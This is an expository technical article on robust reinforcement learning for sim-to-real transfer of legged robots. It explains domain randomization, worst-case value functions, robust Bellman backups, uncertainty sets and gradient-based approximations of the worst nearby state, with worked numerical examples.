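# Robust reinforcement learning for sim-to-real transfer: worst-case value estimates and their errors before training converges

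## Why policies trained in simulation fail on real robots

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a physics simulator and then running it on the physical robot. Training in simulation is cheap and fast, and falls don't damage anything. But no simulator matches its robot exactly, so a controller that walks well in simulation may fall immediately on the real machine. One response, robust reinforcement learning, trains the controller against the worst mismatch within a set limit, so that a real mismatch inside that limit should do no more harm than the worst case in training. The method needs an estimate of the worst outcome from each situation the robot might be in. That estimate usually comes from a neural network that is still learning, and its early errors feed back into the training.

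### How a robot learns from reward

Minitaur is a small four-legged robot with eight motors, two per leg. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) taught it to trot and gallop by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Time is divided into short steps. The robot's state at each step includes the position, tilt and speed of its body, the angles of its joints, and the forces under its feet. The robot takes an action, here a target swing and extension for each leg, and moves to a new state according to the laws of physics. It also receives a reward, here the distance covered in the desired direction minus a small penalty for energy use. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, about six seconds, or ends early if the body tilts by more than half a radian.

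A policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value.

A value function gives the expected return from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state, Q(s, a). Two states can give the same immediate reward but have very different values. For example, the Minitaur robot may be moving forward both in mid-stride and when it is pitching over with no foot under it, but in the second case it will fall and stop moving forward within half a second.

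Many current methods train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, and the actor shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. The critic could learn its estimates by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the rewards, but it usually learns after each step, by bootstrapping. Its training target is then r + γV(s′), where r is the step's reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the critic's current estimate of the next state's value. These targets fluctuate less from one episode to the next, but they are biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an inaccurate critic biases the actor's update too. If γ is 0.99, the step's reward is 1, and the critic estimates the next state's value at 40 when it is really 50, the target is 40.6 instead of 50.5, so it contains nearly all of the critic's error. Errors of that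 size are not unusual early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

### Modelling error and measurement error

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but nobody needs to if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. They divide the reality gap into errors in how the simulator moves the robot and errors in the observations it gives the policy.

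A simulator can get a robot's movement wrong because parameters such as mass and friction are inaccurate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) expected the inertia values for ANYmal, a quadruped the size of a medium dog, to be off by up to about 20% because the design drawings they came from left out cabling and electronics. Contact is harder to model because the equations are inaccurate as well as the parameters. Real materials deform under load and their friction changes with sliding speed, but simulators use point contacts and simplified friction laws to keep the computation fast.

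In legged robots, inaccurate motor models seem to cause the most trouble. A basic simulator instantly delivers whatever torque the policy commands. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) names actuator dynamics as a dominant source of modelling error, and results from two quadrupeds support this. Minitaur's real motors saturate as the current rises, so the robot sank to the floor or failed to lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one ANYmal policy with an ideal motor model and another with a detailed analytical model tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The policy that walked was trained with a small neural network fitted to data from the real motors. On held-out data, the network predicted joint torque with an average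 error of 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal model.

Measurement error comes from the robot's sensors. A simulator can give a policy the exact pose of every body, but a real robot has to infer it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of dexterous robot hands, lists camera calibration, changing light and occlusion among the reasons the inferred pose is wrong. Minitaur reads its tilt from an inertial sensor with a constant bias and random noise. Its heading reading drifted so quickly that Tan and colleagues left it out of the policy's inputs. Simulators that add sensor noise often use Gaussian noise with a fixed spread. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise depends on the state and on what happened just before, so a policy trained in simulation can adapt to the wrong kind of noise.

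Modelling errors and measurement errors affect different parts of the control loop. Suppose T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. With a modelling error, the real T differs from the simulated one, so the same action from the same state leads to a different next state, for example because the robot's foot slips. A measurement error doesn't change T. The robot is in state s, but the sensors report s + δ, so the policy chooses an action a′ suited to s + δ. The next state is then T(s, a′), as it would be if the policy had chosen a′ with a correct measurement.

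Replaying a fixed list of commands on the hardware helps separate dynamics errors from sensing errors. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this test for dynamics errors because, with no policy in the loop, a faulty sensor reading has almost no way to affect the motion, although the motors' own position controllers do read sensors. Delay can cause either kind of error, since commands can reach the motors late and readings can reach the policy late. Tan and colleagues measured 15 to 19 milliseconds of delay around Minitaur's main control loop and reproduced it in simulation by giving the policy old observations.

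Theorists often treat sensor errors and errors in the simulated dynamics as one kind. *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) counts sensor noise, wrong masses and idealized physics as small differences in transition dynamics. This is reasonable for a fixed policy, since a misread sensor changes which state comes next. But it obscures the fact that a sensor error can only send the robot to states that one of its own actions could have reached, while a patch of ice can send it to states that no action would reach without the ice.

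### How a small mismatch grows

A one-step simulator error matters mainly because it can grow over later steps. Suppose the simulator misplaces the robot by at most d per step, and the distance between two nearby states is multiplied by L at each step under the policy. After n steps, the real and simulated robots can differ by as much as d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). If L is 0.9, the policy's feedback keeps correcting the error and the total never exceeds 10d. If L is 1.05, the bound passes 2,600d after a hundred steps, which is about 0.6 seconds for Minitaur. The same simulator error can therefore be harmless under one policy and cause failure under another, which is why training policies to be robust can help.

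Small modelling errors are a bigger problem for walking than for smooth motion, because the equations of motion switch each time a foot lands or lifts. Tan and colleagues note that a tiny discrepancy around such a switch can put the robot on a different trajectory. For example, a foot that touches down slightly early bears weight too soon, and the next step starts from a posture the policy never practised. *Physical AI* quantifies how mistakes compound for policies that imitate an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's own states, its total reward over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. For a thousand steps and one error in ten thousand, T²ε is 100, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect. The theorem does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning,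 but early mistakes can compound there in the same way.

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a policy may exploit feet that sink slightly into the floor or contacts that stick when they should slide. Optimization can therefore bias the policy toward states where the simulator is least reliable.

### Domain randomization

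The most widely used remedy is to train the policy on many simulators. The engineer starts from a nominal environment, the simulator with its best-guess settings, and chooses a range for each parameter that seems doubtful. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value for each of these parameters, runs the policy in the resulting simulator and records the rewards. It then updates the policy on the pooled experience from these episodes. The policy isn't given the drawn values, so it has to move in a way that works across them.

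For Minitaur, Tan and colleagues chose these ranges, among others:

| Parameter | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% of nominal | Known well, from weighing a dismantled robot |
| Inertia | 50–150% of nominal | A rough estimate that assumes uniform density |
| Motor strength | 80–120% of nominal | Wear over time |
| Contact friction | 0.5–1.25 | Rubber feet on various carpets |
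| Latency | 0–40 ms | No real-time operating system on board |
| Tilt-sensor bias | −0.05 to 0.05 radian | Bias in real readings |

Domain randomization maximizes the average of J(π, ξ) over random draws of the simulator parameters ξ, where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely walk on hardware without further training.

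Domain randomization has two limits. The first is that it covers only the variations somebody thought to include. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows this algebraically by moving every effect of the randomized parameters to one side of the equations of motion. Randomizing the parameters turns out to be equivalent to adding an extra torque at each joint, and the simulator's equations fix the form of that torque. If the real discrepancy has a different form, no choice of parameter ranges will reproduce it. The paper's examples include hysteresis in the gears and the uneven torque of a motor as it turns, which simplified actuator models leave out.

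Tan and colleagues trained controllers in a simulator without the improved motor and delay models, applying random pushes to the simulated robot. The best of these controllers did well in simulation but poorly on the real robot, because the random pushes could not make up for the inaccurate motor model.

The choice of randomization ranges is also still largely empirical, according to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), and poor choices can cause failures. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a legged robot trained with friction ranges set too high relied on grip that the real floor did not have. Training with payload masses set too high made the robot carry its body so high that it tipped over. Widening all the ranges covers more possible robots, but it makes the policy harder to train and tends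 to make the robot move too cautiously.

Domain randomization is also limited because it maximizes average return across simulators. Suppose policy A earns 100 in nine of ten simulators but falls over and earns nothing in the tenth, while policy B earns 80 in all ten. Domain randomization would favor A, which averages 90 to B's 80. If the real robot resembles the tenth simulator, A is the wrong choice, and nothing in the training objective would show this. Random sampling may also rarely produce the most harmful combination of conditions. *Keep on Going*, a humanoid study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, reports that policies trained with randomization survived 94.4% of randomly varied trials but none in which a trained adversary chose the disturbances.

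### Training for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning changes the objective. For each policy, find the simulator in which it does worst, and then choose the policy whose worst result is best:

max over π of min over T ∈ 𝒯 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The collection 𝒯, called the uncertainty set, contains all the alternative dynamics the policy must handle. In the example above, this objective favors B, because a worst case of 80 is better than a worst case of zero.

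Changing the objective does not by itself remove the first limit, because someone still has to choose the set 𝒯, but it can loosen that limit, depending on how 𝒯 is defined. Chen, Liu and Katz allow any dynamics whose next state lies within a distance ε of the nominal simulator's prediction. This set is not defined by particular parameters, so it includes effects such as gear hysteresis and soft carpet, as long as they shift each next state by less than ε.

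Optimizing for the worst case lowers average performance. In the ten simulators, policy B earns 20 less than A in each of the nine ordinary ones and 80 more in the tenth, so its average is ten points lower. Randomization can have a similar effect. When Tan and colleagues tested their controllers across a range of altered simulators, those trained with randomization had less variable returns but also a lower mean. This can happen even though randomization maximizes an average, because the tests changed one parameter at a time and left the rest at their nominal values, which is milder than the variation in training.

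Worst-case training goes further in the same direction. Chen, Liu and Katz expect it to perform slightly worse than randomization in the average case, and consider that acceptable where failure is dangerous. The size of the loss depends on 𝒯. If 𝒯 is so wide that it includes a floor on which nothing can walk, every policy has the same low minimum and the objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reasonably concludes that conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and wastes performance otherwise. One compromise is EPOpt, a 2017 method that trains on the worst fraction of a collection of simulators instead of the single worst.

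### From control theory to neural networks

Designing for the worst case is older than deep learning. Control engineers of the 1960s could compute optimal controllers for a known linear system with random disturbances, but these were guaranteed to be optimal only if the model was correct. In the 1980s they developed H-infinity control, which picks the controller that minimizes the system's sensitivity to the most harmful disturbance. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this turned out to be equivalent to a game between two players with exactly opposed goals, one choosing the controls and the other the disturbances. Robust optimization has the same nested structure, with an outer search for the best design and an inner search for the worst circumstances.

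Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, applied the max-min objective to sequential decisions in 2005. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), whose library *RobustRLlib* collects 17 robust learning algorithms, credit these two papers with the classical form of the objective. Both papers use dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version, called the robust Bellman backup, replaces the expected value of the next state with the worst value that the uncertainty set allows.

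Researchers applied the same objective to deep reinforcement learning about a decade later. Some methods train a second network to apply disruptive forces to the robot, while others use a single agent and build the worst case into the critic's training targets. Other work addresses sensor errors with an adversary that corrupts the policy's observations but leaves the physics unchanged.

Classical dynamic programming uses a table with one entry per state, so it can find the worst successor by searching a list. Minitaur's states form a continuum, and no computer can run every member of 𝒯 from every one of them. Training with neural networks therefore approximates the worst case with the critic's lowest value among states near the one the simulator produced. The critic's errors affect both which state is chosen and the value assigned to it, and bootstrapping carries both errors into the next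 round of targets. Chen, Liu and Katz identify this as the weak point of the approach, since it makes training sensitive to errors in the value estimate before learning has converged, when the critic is least accurate about which states are dangerous.

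## The worst-case value function and its exact computation

A computer can find the worst-case values exactly by using a table that stores one value per state, however bad its first guesses were. This calculation shows what neural-network methods are meant to estimate and which guarantees require a complete table.

### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, the standard model of learning from reward, combines the states, actions, rewards r(s, a) and discount factor introduced earlier with a transition kernel P, giving the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on s and a. A robust Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards but replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒯 of kernels. Usually 𝒯 contains every kernel within some distance of a nominal kernel P⁰, which describes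 the simulator.

The worst-case value of a state under a policy is the lowest expected return that any kernel in the set produces from that state:

V(s) = min over P ∈ 𝒯 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

The optimal worst-case value is the highest V(s) that any policy can achieve. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) explain in *ORVIT* that the worst-case value is useful in practice because it is a lower bound on the real system's return if that system's dynamics lie inside the set. An estimate that is too high is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

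The robust Bellman backup avoids checking every kernel in 𝒯 by breaking the problem into single steps:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min over p ∈ 𝒯(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)

Here 𝒯(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that the set allows after action a in state s, and V(s′) is the largest Q(s′, b) over the actions b available in s′. Evaluating a fixed policy, instead of searching for the best one, replaces this maximum with the average of Q(s′, b) over the policy's actions. One sweep applies the backup to every state-action pair. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues call repeated sweeps robust Q-iteration in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022). Each sweep solves a separate minimization for every pair, so the procedure takes much more computation than ordinary Q-iteration.

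### Why the adversary's choices must be independent

The backup finds the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. This gives the right answer only if the adversary can combine all those choices into one kernel in the set. A set with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular.

Many natural uncertainty sets are not rectangular. Suppose a floor has a single friction coefficient, either low or high, and a robot has to cross a slope and then a carpet seam. The robot loses 10 units of reward if friction is low, because it slides on the slope, and also loses 10 if friction is high, because its toe catches on the seam. Ignoring discounting, it loses 10 in total on either floor. The robust backup uses low friction on the slope and high friction at the seam, which gives a loss of 20 that neither floor would cause. The result is still a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary.

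Keeping the choices linked would be more realistic, but it makes the problem much harder. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) cites a proof by Wiesemann and co-workers that solving a robust process without rectangularity can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. A compromise is s-rectangularity, where the adversary's choices are independent between states but can be linked across actions within a state. This is less pessimistic, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random, because a predictable action lets the adversary use its whole budget on that action. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under either condition, according to *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimal worst-case value is the only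 solution of the robust Bellman equation.

Papers also differ on whether the adversary can change the transition kernel over time. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) allows a new kernel at every time step, while *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) keeps one kernel for the whole run. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, the two definitions give the same values because both value functions satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution.

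### A worked backup

Jiao and Li measure the distance between kernels by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to one of two next states, worth 10 and 0. In the simulator, the better state has probability 0.9, so the expected next value is 9. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. An adversary that can move 0.1 of probability mass lowers the better state's probability from 0.9 to 0.8. The expected next value falls to 8, and the robust target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

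With more than two outcomes, the adversary takes probability from the highest-valued states first and gives it all to the lowest-valued one. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the expected next value can fall by at most the range of values times the total variation distance. In the example, this bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly how much the adversary lowers the expected value.

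The losses add up over time. A robot that earns 1 per step and never falls in the simulator has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If an adversary can move 0.01 of probability at each step to a fallen state with value 0, the worst-case value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V is about 50. With 0.1 of probability per step, V is about 9. Even the 1% budget gives the robot a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps, so anyone choosing the size of an uncertainty set should check what it implies over a whole episode.

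### Why starting errors die out

The robust backup is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables of values closer together. If two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most D in every entry, their state values also differ by at most D, and so do the averages of those values under any one distribution p. The adversary may choose a different distribution for each table, but the two minimum averages still differ by at most D. This is because the distribution that is worst for Q₂ gives Q₁ an average at most D above Q₂'s minimum, and Q₁'s own minimum is no higher than that average. The same argument works with the tables swapped. The backup then multiplies both minima by γ and adds the same reward to each, so the results differ by at most γD.

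If Q₂ is the table of true worst-case values, the backup leaves it unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the largest error in Q₁ by γ or less. With a discount of 0.99, the error falls to at most about 0.37 of its initial size after 100 sweeps and 0.007 after 500, so an initial error of 50 shrinks to at most about 18 and then about 0.3. This holds even if the starting table ranks the states wrongly and the adversary at first sends the robot to states that are not dangerous. The adversary's choices improve as the values become more accurate.

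*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property for a different pessimistic backup, which subtracts a penalty from the values of state-action pairs with little data. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a table that starts at zero, the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). This bound also holds for the robust backup. At γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 1.

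All of this assumes that each sweep computes the backup exactly for every entry, which training a neural network does not do.

### Learning worst-case values from samples

A learner often doesn't know the probabilities in P⁰ and only sees the transitions that the simulator produces. Ordinary Q-learning handles this by moving Q(s, a) a small way towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the observed next state. Because s′ comes from the nominal kernel, the average of r + γV(s′) is the nominal target, 9.1 in the example.

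Jiao and Li correct the target by sometimes replacing the observed next state with the lowest-valued state in the table. In the example, the learner would make this swap on one in nine arrivals at the better state, which cuts that state's effective probability from 0.9 to 0.8. In general, the algorithm finds a threshold value for each pair. It always replaces next states above the threshold, keeps those below it, and replaces those at the threshold just often enough to use up the rest of the budget.

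The threshold depends on the value estimates, which change during training, so Jiao and Li divide training into stages. In one stage the algorithm holds a value function fixed and estimates its thresholds, and in the next it uses that function and those thresholds to compute targets.

Surprisingly, their bound on the number of samples is sometimes lower than the comparable bound for ordinary Q-learning. If the adversary may move a fraction σ of probability and σ is larger than 1 − γ, the main term is smaller by a factor of σ/(1 − γ), which is ten for σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. This is probably because the adversary narrows the range of values, which makes them easier to estimate. The falling robot's values ranged up to 100 without an adversary but only to about 9 with this one.

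### Contamination sets and the lowest value

Wang and Zou use an uncertainty set that needs no thresholds. With probability 1 − R the next state comes from the nominal kernel, and with probability R the adversary picks it freely. The adversary will always pick the state with the lowest value, so the minimization has a closed form:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ[(1 − R) · Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + R · min over all states x of V(x)]

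Wang and Zou minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, so their version has a maximum in place of the minimum. To learn from samples, the algorithm replaces the sum with the value of the observed next state. Wang and Zou prove that this converges to the exact worst-case values, and their bound on the number of samples needed matches one for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor.

In the worked example, R = 0.1 gives an expected next value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 and a target of 8.29. The total variation target was lower, at 8.2, because that adversary took probability only from the better state, whereas contamination takes a tenth of the probability of every outcome, including the one already worth nothing. Any distribution that contamination can produce with probability R also lies within total variation distance R of the nominal one. The total variation set therefore contains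 the contamination set, so its worst-case value can be no higher and it is the more conservative of the two. Wang and Zou note the containment but call the total variation set less conservative.

The closed form requires the lowest value over all states, wherever the robot currently is. This minimum is easy to find in a table, but Panaganti and colleagues consider finding it infeasible once a function approximator replaces the table. Using the minimum over all states also makes the adversary physically implausible, because it could put an upright robot on its back one control step later. If the table badly underestimates the value of one state, that error lowers the target of every state-action pair until later sweeps correct it.

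A common way to avoid the search is to assume a fail state, which earns no reward and can never be left. If rewards are never negative, the lowest value is then known to be zero. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The assumption fits less well when the reward includes an energy penalty, as Minitaur's did, because a robot that struggles without moving can then have a lower value than one that has fallen. Ghosh and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to justify when the real system's dynamics are unknown. They also note that the worst-case kernel may lead to states the learner never visited in training, a problem that fail states hide by removing the need to know anything about those states.

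### Capping next-state values

A simple change to Q-learning has a similar effect. *Clipped Q-Learning* (2026) shows that capping the next state's value at a chosen threshold acts as a robust backup, as if highly rewarding outcomes were less reliable than they are in the training environment. The paper proves that the capped version learns efficiently, and reports that adding the cap to a deep Q-learning method can make it more robust when the test environment differs from the training one.

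The connection is easiest to see in a formula that Panaganti and colleagues derive for total variation sets. After some rearrangement, it gives the worst-case expected next value as

max over η ≥ V_min of { E[min(V(s′), η)] − σ(η − V_min) }

where the expectation uses the nominal kernel, σ is the probability the adversary may move, V_min is the lowest value over all states, and η is a cap. Suppose the next state is worth 20 with probability 0.05, 10 with probability 0.85, and 0 otherwise. The nominal average is 9.5. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 takes all of the probability from the first outcome and another 0.05 from the second, which leaves 0.8 × 10 = 8. In the formula the best cap is η = 10, which gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the first outcome were worth 200, the nominal average would jump to 18.5 but the worst-case figure would still be 8. A rare but enormous next-state value therefore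 has no influence on this target, whether it is real or an error in the table.

A cap does not exactly match a total variation set. The formula for the set also subtracts a penalty, and its best cap varies across state-action pairs. A single fixed cap has no effect where next states are worth less than the threshold and a strong effect where they are worth much more.

Capping only adds robustness if the threshold is below some of the true values. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) proves that clipping at valid upper and lower bounds on the optimal values doesn't change the final values. For example, if rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100, so a cap at 100 can remove an early overestimate but doesn't make the policy more cautious. A cap at 60 changes the final values if some states are worth more than 60.

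### From uncertain transitions to nearby states

In total variation and contamination sets, moving probability to a fallen robot counts as much against the adversary's limit as moving it to a posture one millimetre away. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the states are. In its simplest form, it is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. With a limit of ε, the adversary can shift the whole distribution by ε, or a tenth of it by 10ε.

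A robot's states form a continuum, so the adversary would have to search an infinite-dimensional space of distributions. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, reduce this to a search over nearby states. They begin with a result from optimal transport theory that rewrites the robust target as

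r(s, a) + γ · max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over s′ of { V(s′) + λ(d(s′, s̃) − ε) }]

where s̃ is the next state that the simulator produces, d is the distance between states, and λ acts as a price on distance. When λ is high, the adversary stays near s̃. When λ is low, it can afford to look further away for a worse state.

Next, they replace the expectation with a single simulated next state s̃. What remains is the Lagrangian dual of a simpler problem, which is to minimize V(s′) while keeping s′ within ε of s̃. A problem and its dual don't always have the same answer, but here they do if both V and the distance are convex functions of s′, meaning that a straight line between two points on the function's graph never passes below the graph. Under this assumption the target becomes

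r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ with d(s′, s̃) ≤ ε of V(s′)

Suppose the simulator predicts a tilt of 0.10 radian, where the value is 40, and the value falls steadily to 36 at 0.12 radian. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the target drops from 40.6 to 36.64. The calculation does not require changing the simulator's physics.

The distance is convex for ordinary choices, but the value function usually isn't. Kuang and colleagues say that convexity can hold when rewards, transitions and policies are linear and deterministic and the task has a finite length. A balancing robot's value has nearly the opposite shape, with a peak when the robot is upright and a steep drop where it begins to fall. Suppose every state within 0.1 of s̃ is worth 10, every state from there on is worth 0, and ε is 0.01. The nearby-state target does not reflect the drop, because all states within 0.01 are worth 10.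 The Wasserstein adversary can lower the expected value to 9 by moving a tenth of the probability a distance of 0.1, which uses all of ε (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Errors of this kind always make the nearby-state target too optimistic, because the Wasserstein adversary can also make any shift of at most ε.

The two are equal, without any convexity assumption, if the simulator and all the alternatives in the set are deterministic. The Wasserstein distance between two deterministic outcomes is the distance between the two states, so the set contains exactly the next states within ε of s̃. The example with the steep drop doesn't meet this condition, because the simulator was deterministic but the adversary's alternative was a 10% chance of falling. A worn gear that shifts every step by a few millimetres does meet it. Ice that the robot hits on one step in ten meets it only if the state includes where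 the ice is.

Kuang and colleagues then use the nearby-state minimum, averaged over the simulator's next states, as an objective in its own right, and call the result a state-conservative Markov decision process. Its backup is also a contraction, and setting ε to 0 recovers ordinary reinforcement learning. They measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, so the adversary can shift every joint angle and velocity by up to ε at once. Chen, Liu and Katz use essentially the same set. Exhaustive search for the worst nearby state is infeasible with dozens of coordinates, so practical methods estimate it from the critic's gradient.

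### The worst-case value under sensor error

In the state-conservative process the robot really is moved to s′, and the policy then acts on its true new state. Sensor error needs a different definition. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the usual one, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, the adversary picks a false reading s̃ from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action from s̃, but the environment moves on from s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies

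V(s) = min over s̃ ∈ B(s) of Σ π(a | s̃)[r(s, a) + γ · Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a)V(s′)]

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states.

Suppose stepping left from s is worth 10 and stepping right is worth 2. If the policy steps left when it reads s correctly but right for some reading within the permitted error, its worst-case value is 2. If it stepped left for every permitted reading, its worst-case value would be 10 under the same physics. The harm from sensor error depends on how sharply the policy's actions change with the reading, whereas the harm from errors in the dynamics depends on how sharply the value changes with the state. A policy that ignores its sensors is unaffected by sensor error, but a push can still knock the robot over.

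Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that the return a policy loses to the worst sensor errors is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between its action probabilities with and without those errors, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This corrects the constant in an earlier bound, but the result is still loose for long tasks. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore useful only if the average distance is below 0.01.

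Finding the best policy is also harder under sensor error. In an (s, a)-rectangular robust process, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that an optimal policy of this kind may not exist when readings can be false. One reading can stand for several true states, so a change of action that helps in one may hurt in another. The equation above can evaluate a given policy exactly, but adding a maximum over actions to it does not produce the best policy. A policy that also uses earlier readings may do better, because they can help distinguish those states.

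## Estimating the worst case from a learned critic

The state-conservative target uses the lowest value among all states within ε of the simulated next state. A neural critic gives no direct way to find that minimum, so training methods approximate it.

### Why the minimum has no formula

Kuang and colleagues let each coordinate of the state move by up to ε, so the permitted states fill a box centred on the simulated one. If the critic were a linear function of the state, its lowest value would always lie at a corner of the box, and the sign of each coefficient would determine which corner. Neural critics are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A ReLU critic is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and its lowest point may be at a corner, on an edge or at a crease inside the box. No simple formula gives that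 point from the network's weights.

Checking every corner is also infeasible for larger robots. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state coordinates, so its box has 131,072 corners. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 coordinates and about 2.6 × 10³³ corners. Even checking every corner could miss a minimum inside the box.

Training also requires finding the minimum very often. Kuang and colleagues update their networks a million times in most tasks, each time on 256 stored transitions. Each transition requires one minimum for the critic and another for the actor, so a single run involves about 512 million minimizations. Their critic estimates Q(s, a), so the value of a state is an average over the actions the policy might take there, U(s) = E[Q(s, a)]. A search for the minimum would have to estimate this average by sampling actions at every state it visited.

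### The gradient-based regularizer

Kuang and colleagues avoid the search by treating U as linear inside the box. A first-order Taylor expansion around s gives

U(s′) ≈ U(s) + Σ gᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ)

where gᵢ is the slope of U along coordinate i, measured at s. Each difference s′ᵢ − sᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. Its term is lowest when the coordinate moves by the full ε in the downhill direction, which contributes −ε|gᵢ|. Since the coordinates move independently, all of them can do this at once:

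min U(s′) ≈ U(s) − ε Σ |gᵢ|

The right-hand side is the gradient-based regularizer. In the earlier tilt example, the value was 40 and fell by 200 per radian, so with ε = 0.02 the regularizer gives 40 − 0.02 × 200 = 36. This estimate is exact because the slope was constant. If the value also rose by 30 for each unit of a second coordinate, the estimate would drop to 40 − 0.02 × 230 = 35.4.

The method takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to find gradients. It assumes the slopes at s hold across the whole box. For a smooth function of one variable, the error is at most ½Mε², where M is the largest curvature in the box, so halving ε cuts this bound to a quarter.

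Because the penalty is a sum over coordinates, the same ε is more severe for a robot with more coordinates. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11, about a tenth as many as Ant. If the average slope were equal in both tasks, the penalty in Ant would be about ten times as large as in Hopper.

### Evaluating the critic at the worst point

The derivation identifies a particular corner of the box as well as a value. The fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to find small changes that make image classifiers fail, moves to that corner and evaluates the critic there:

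ŝ = s − ε · sign(g), with V(ŝ) as the estimate

Here sign(g) is +1, −1 or 0 in each coordinate. FGSM requires one backward pass and one more evaluation of the critic. It uses the slopes at s only to choose the corner, then evaluates the critic there to find how far the value falls. Because ŝ is a permitted state, V(ŝ) cannot be below the critic's true minimum over the box, whereas the regularizer's estimate can be.

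Learned critics are usually nonconvex, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, therefore consider the linear approximation unreliable. They use projected gradient descent instead:

1. Start at the state s.
2. Compute the critic's gradient at the current point.
3. Move each coordinate by a small step η in the direction that lowers the value.
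4. If a coordinate has moved more than ε from its starting value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then evaluate the critic at the final point.

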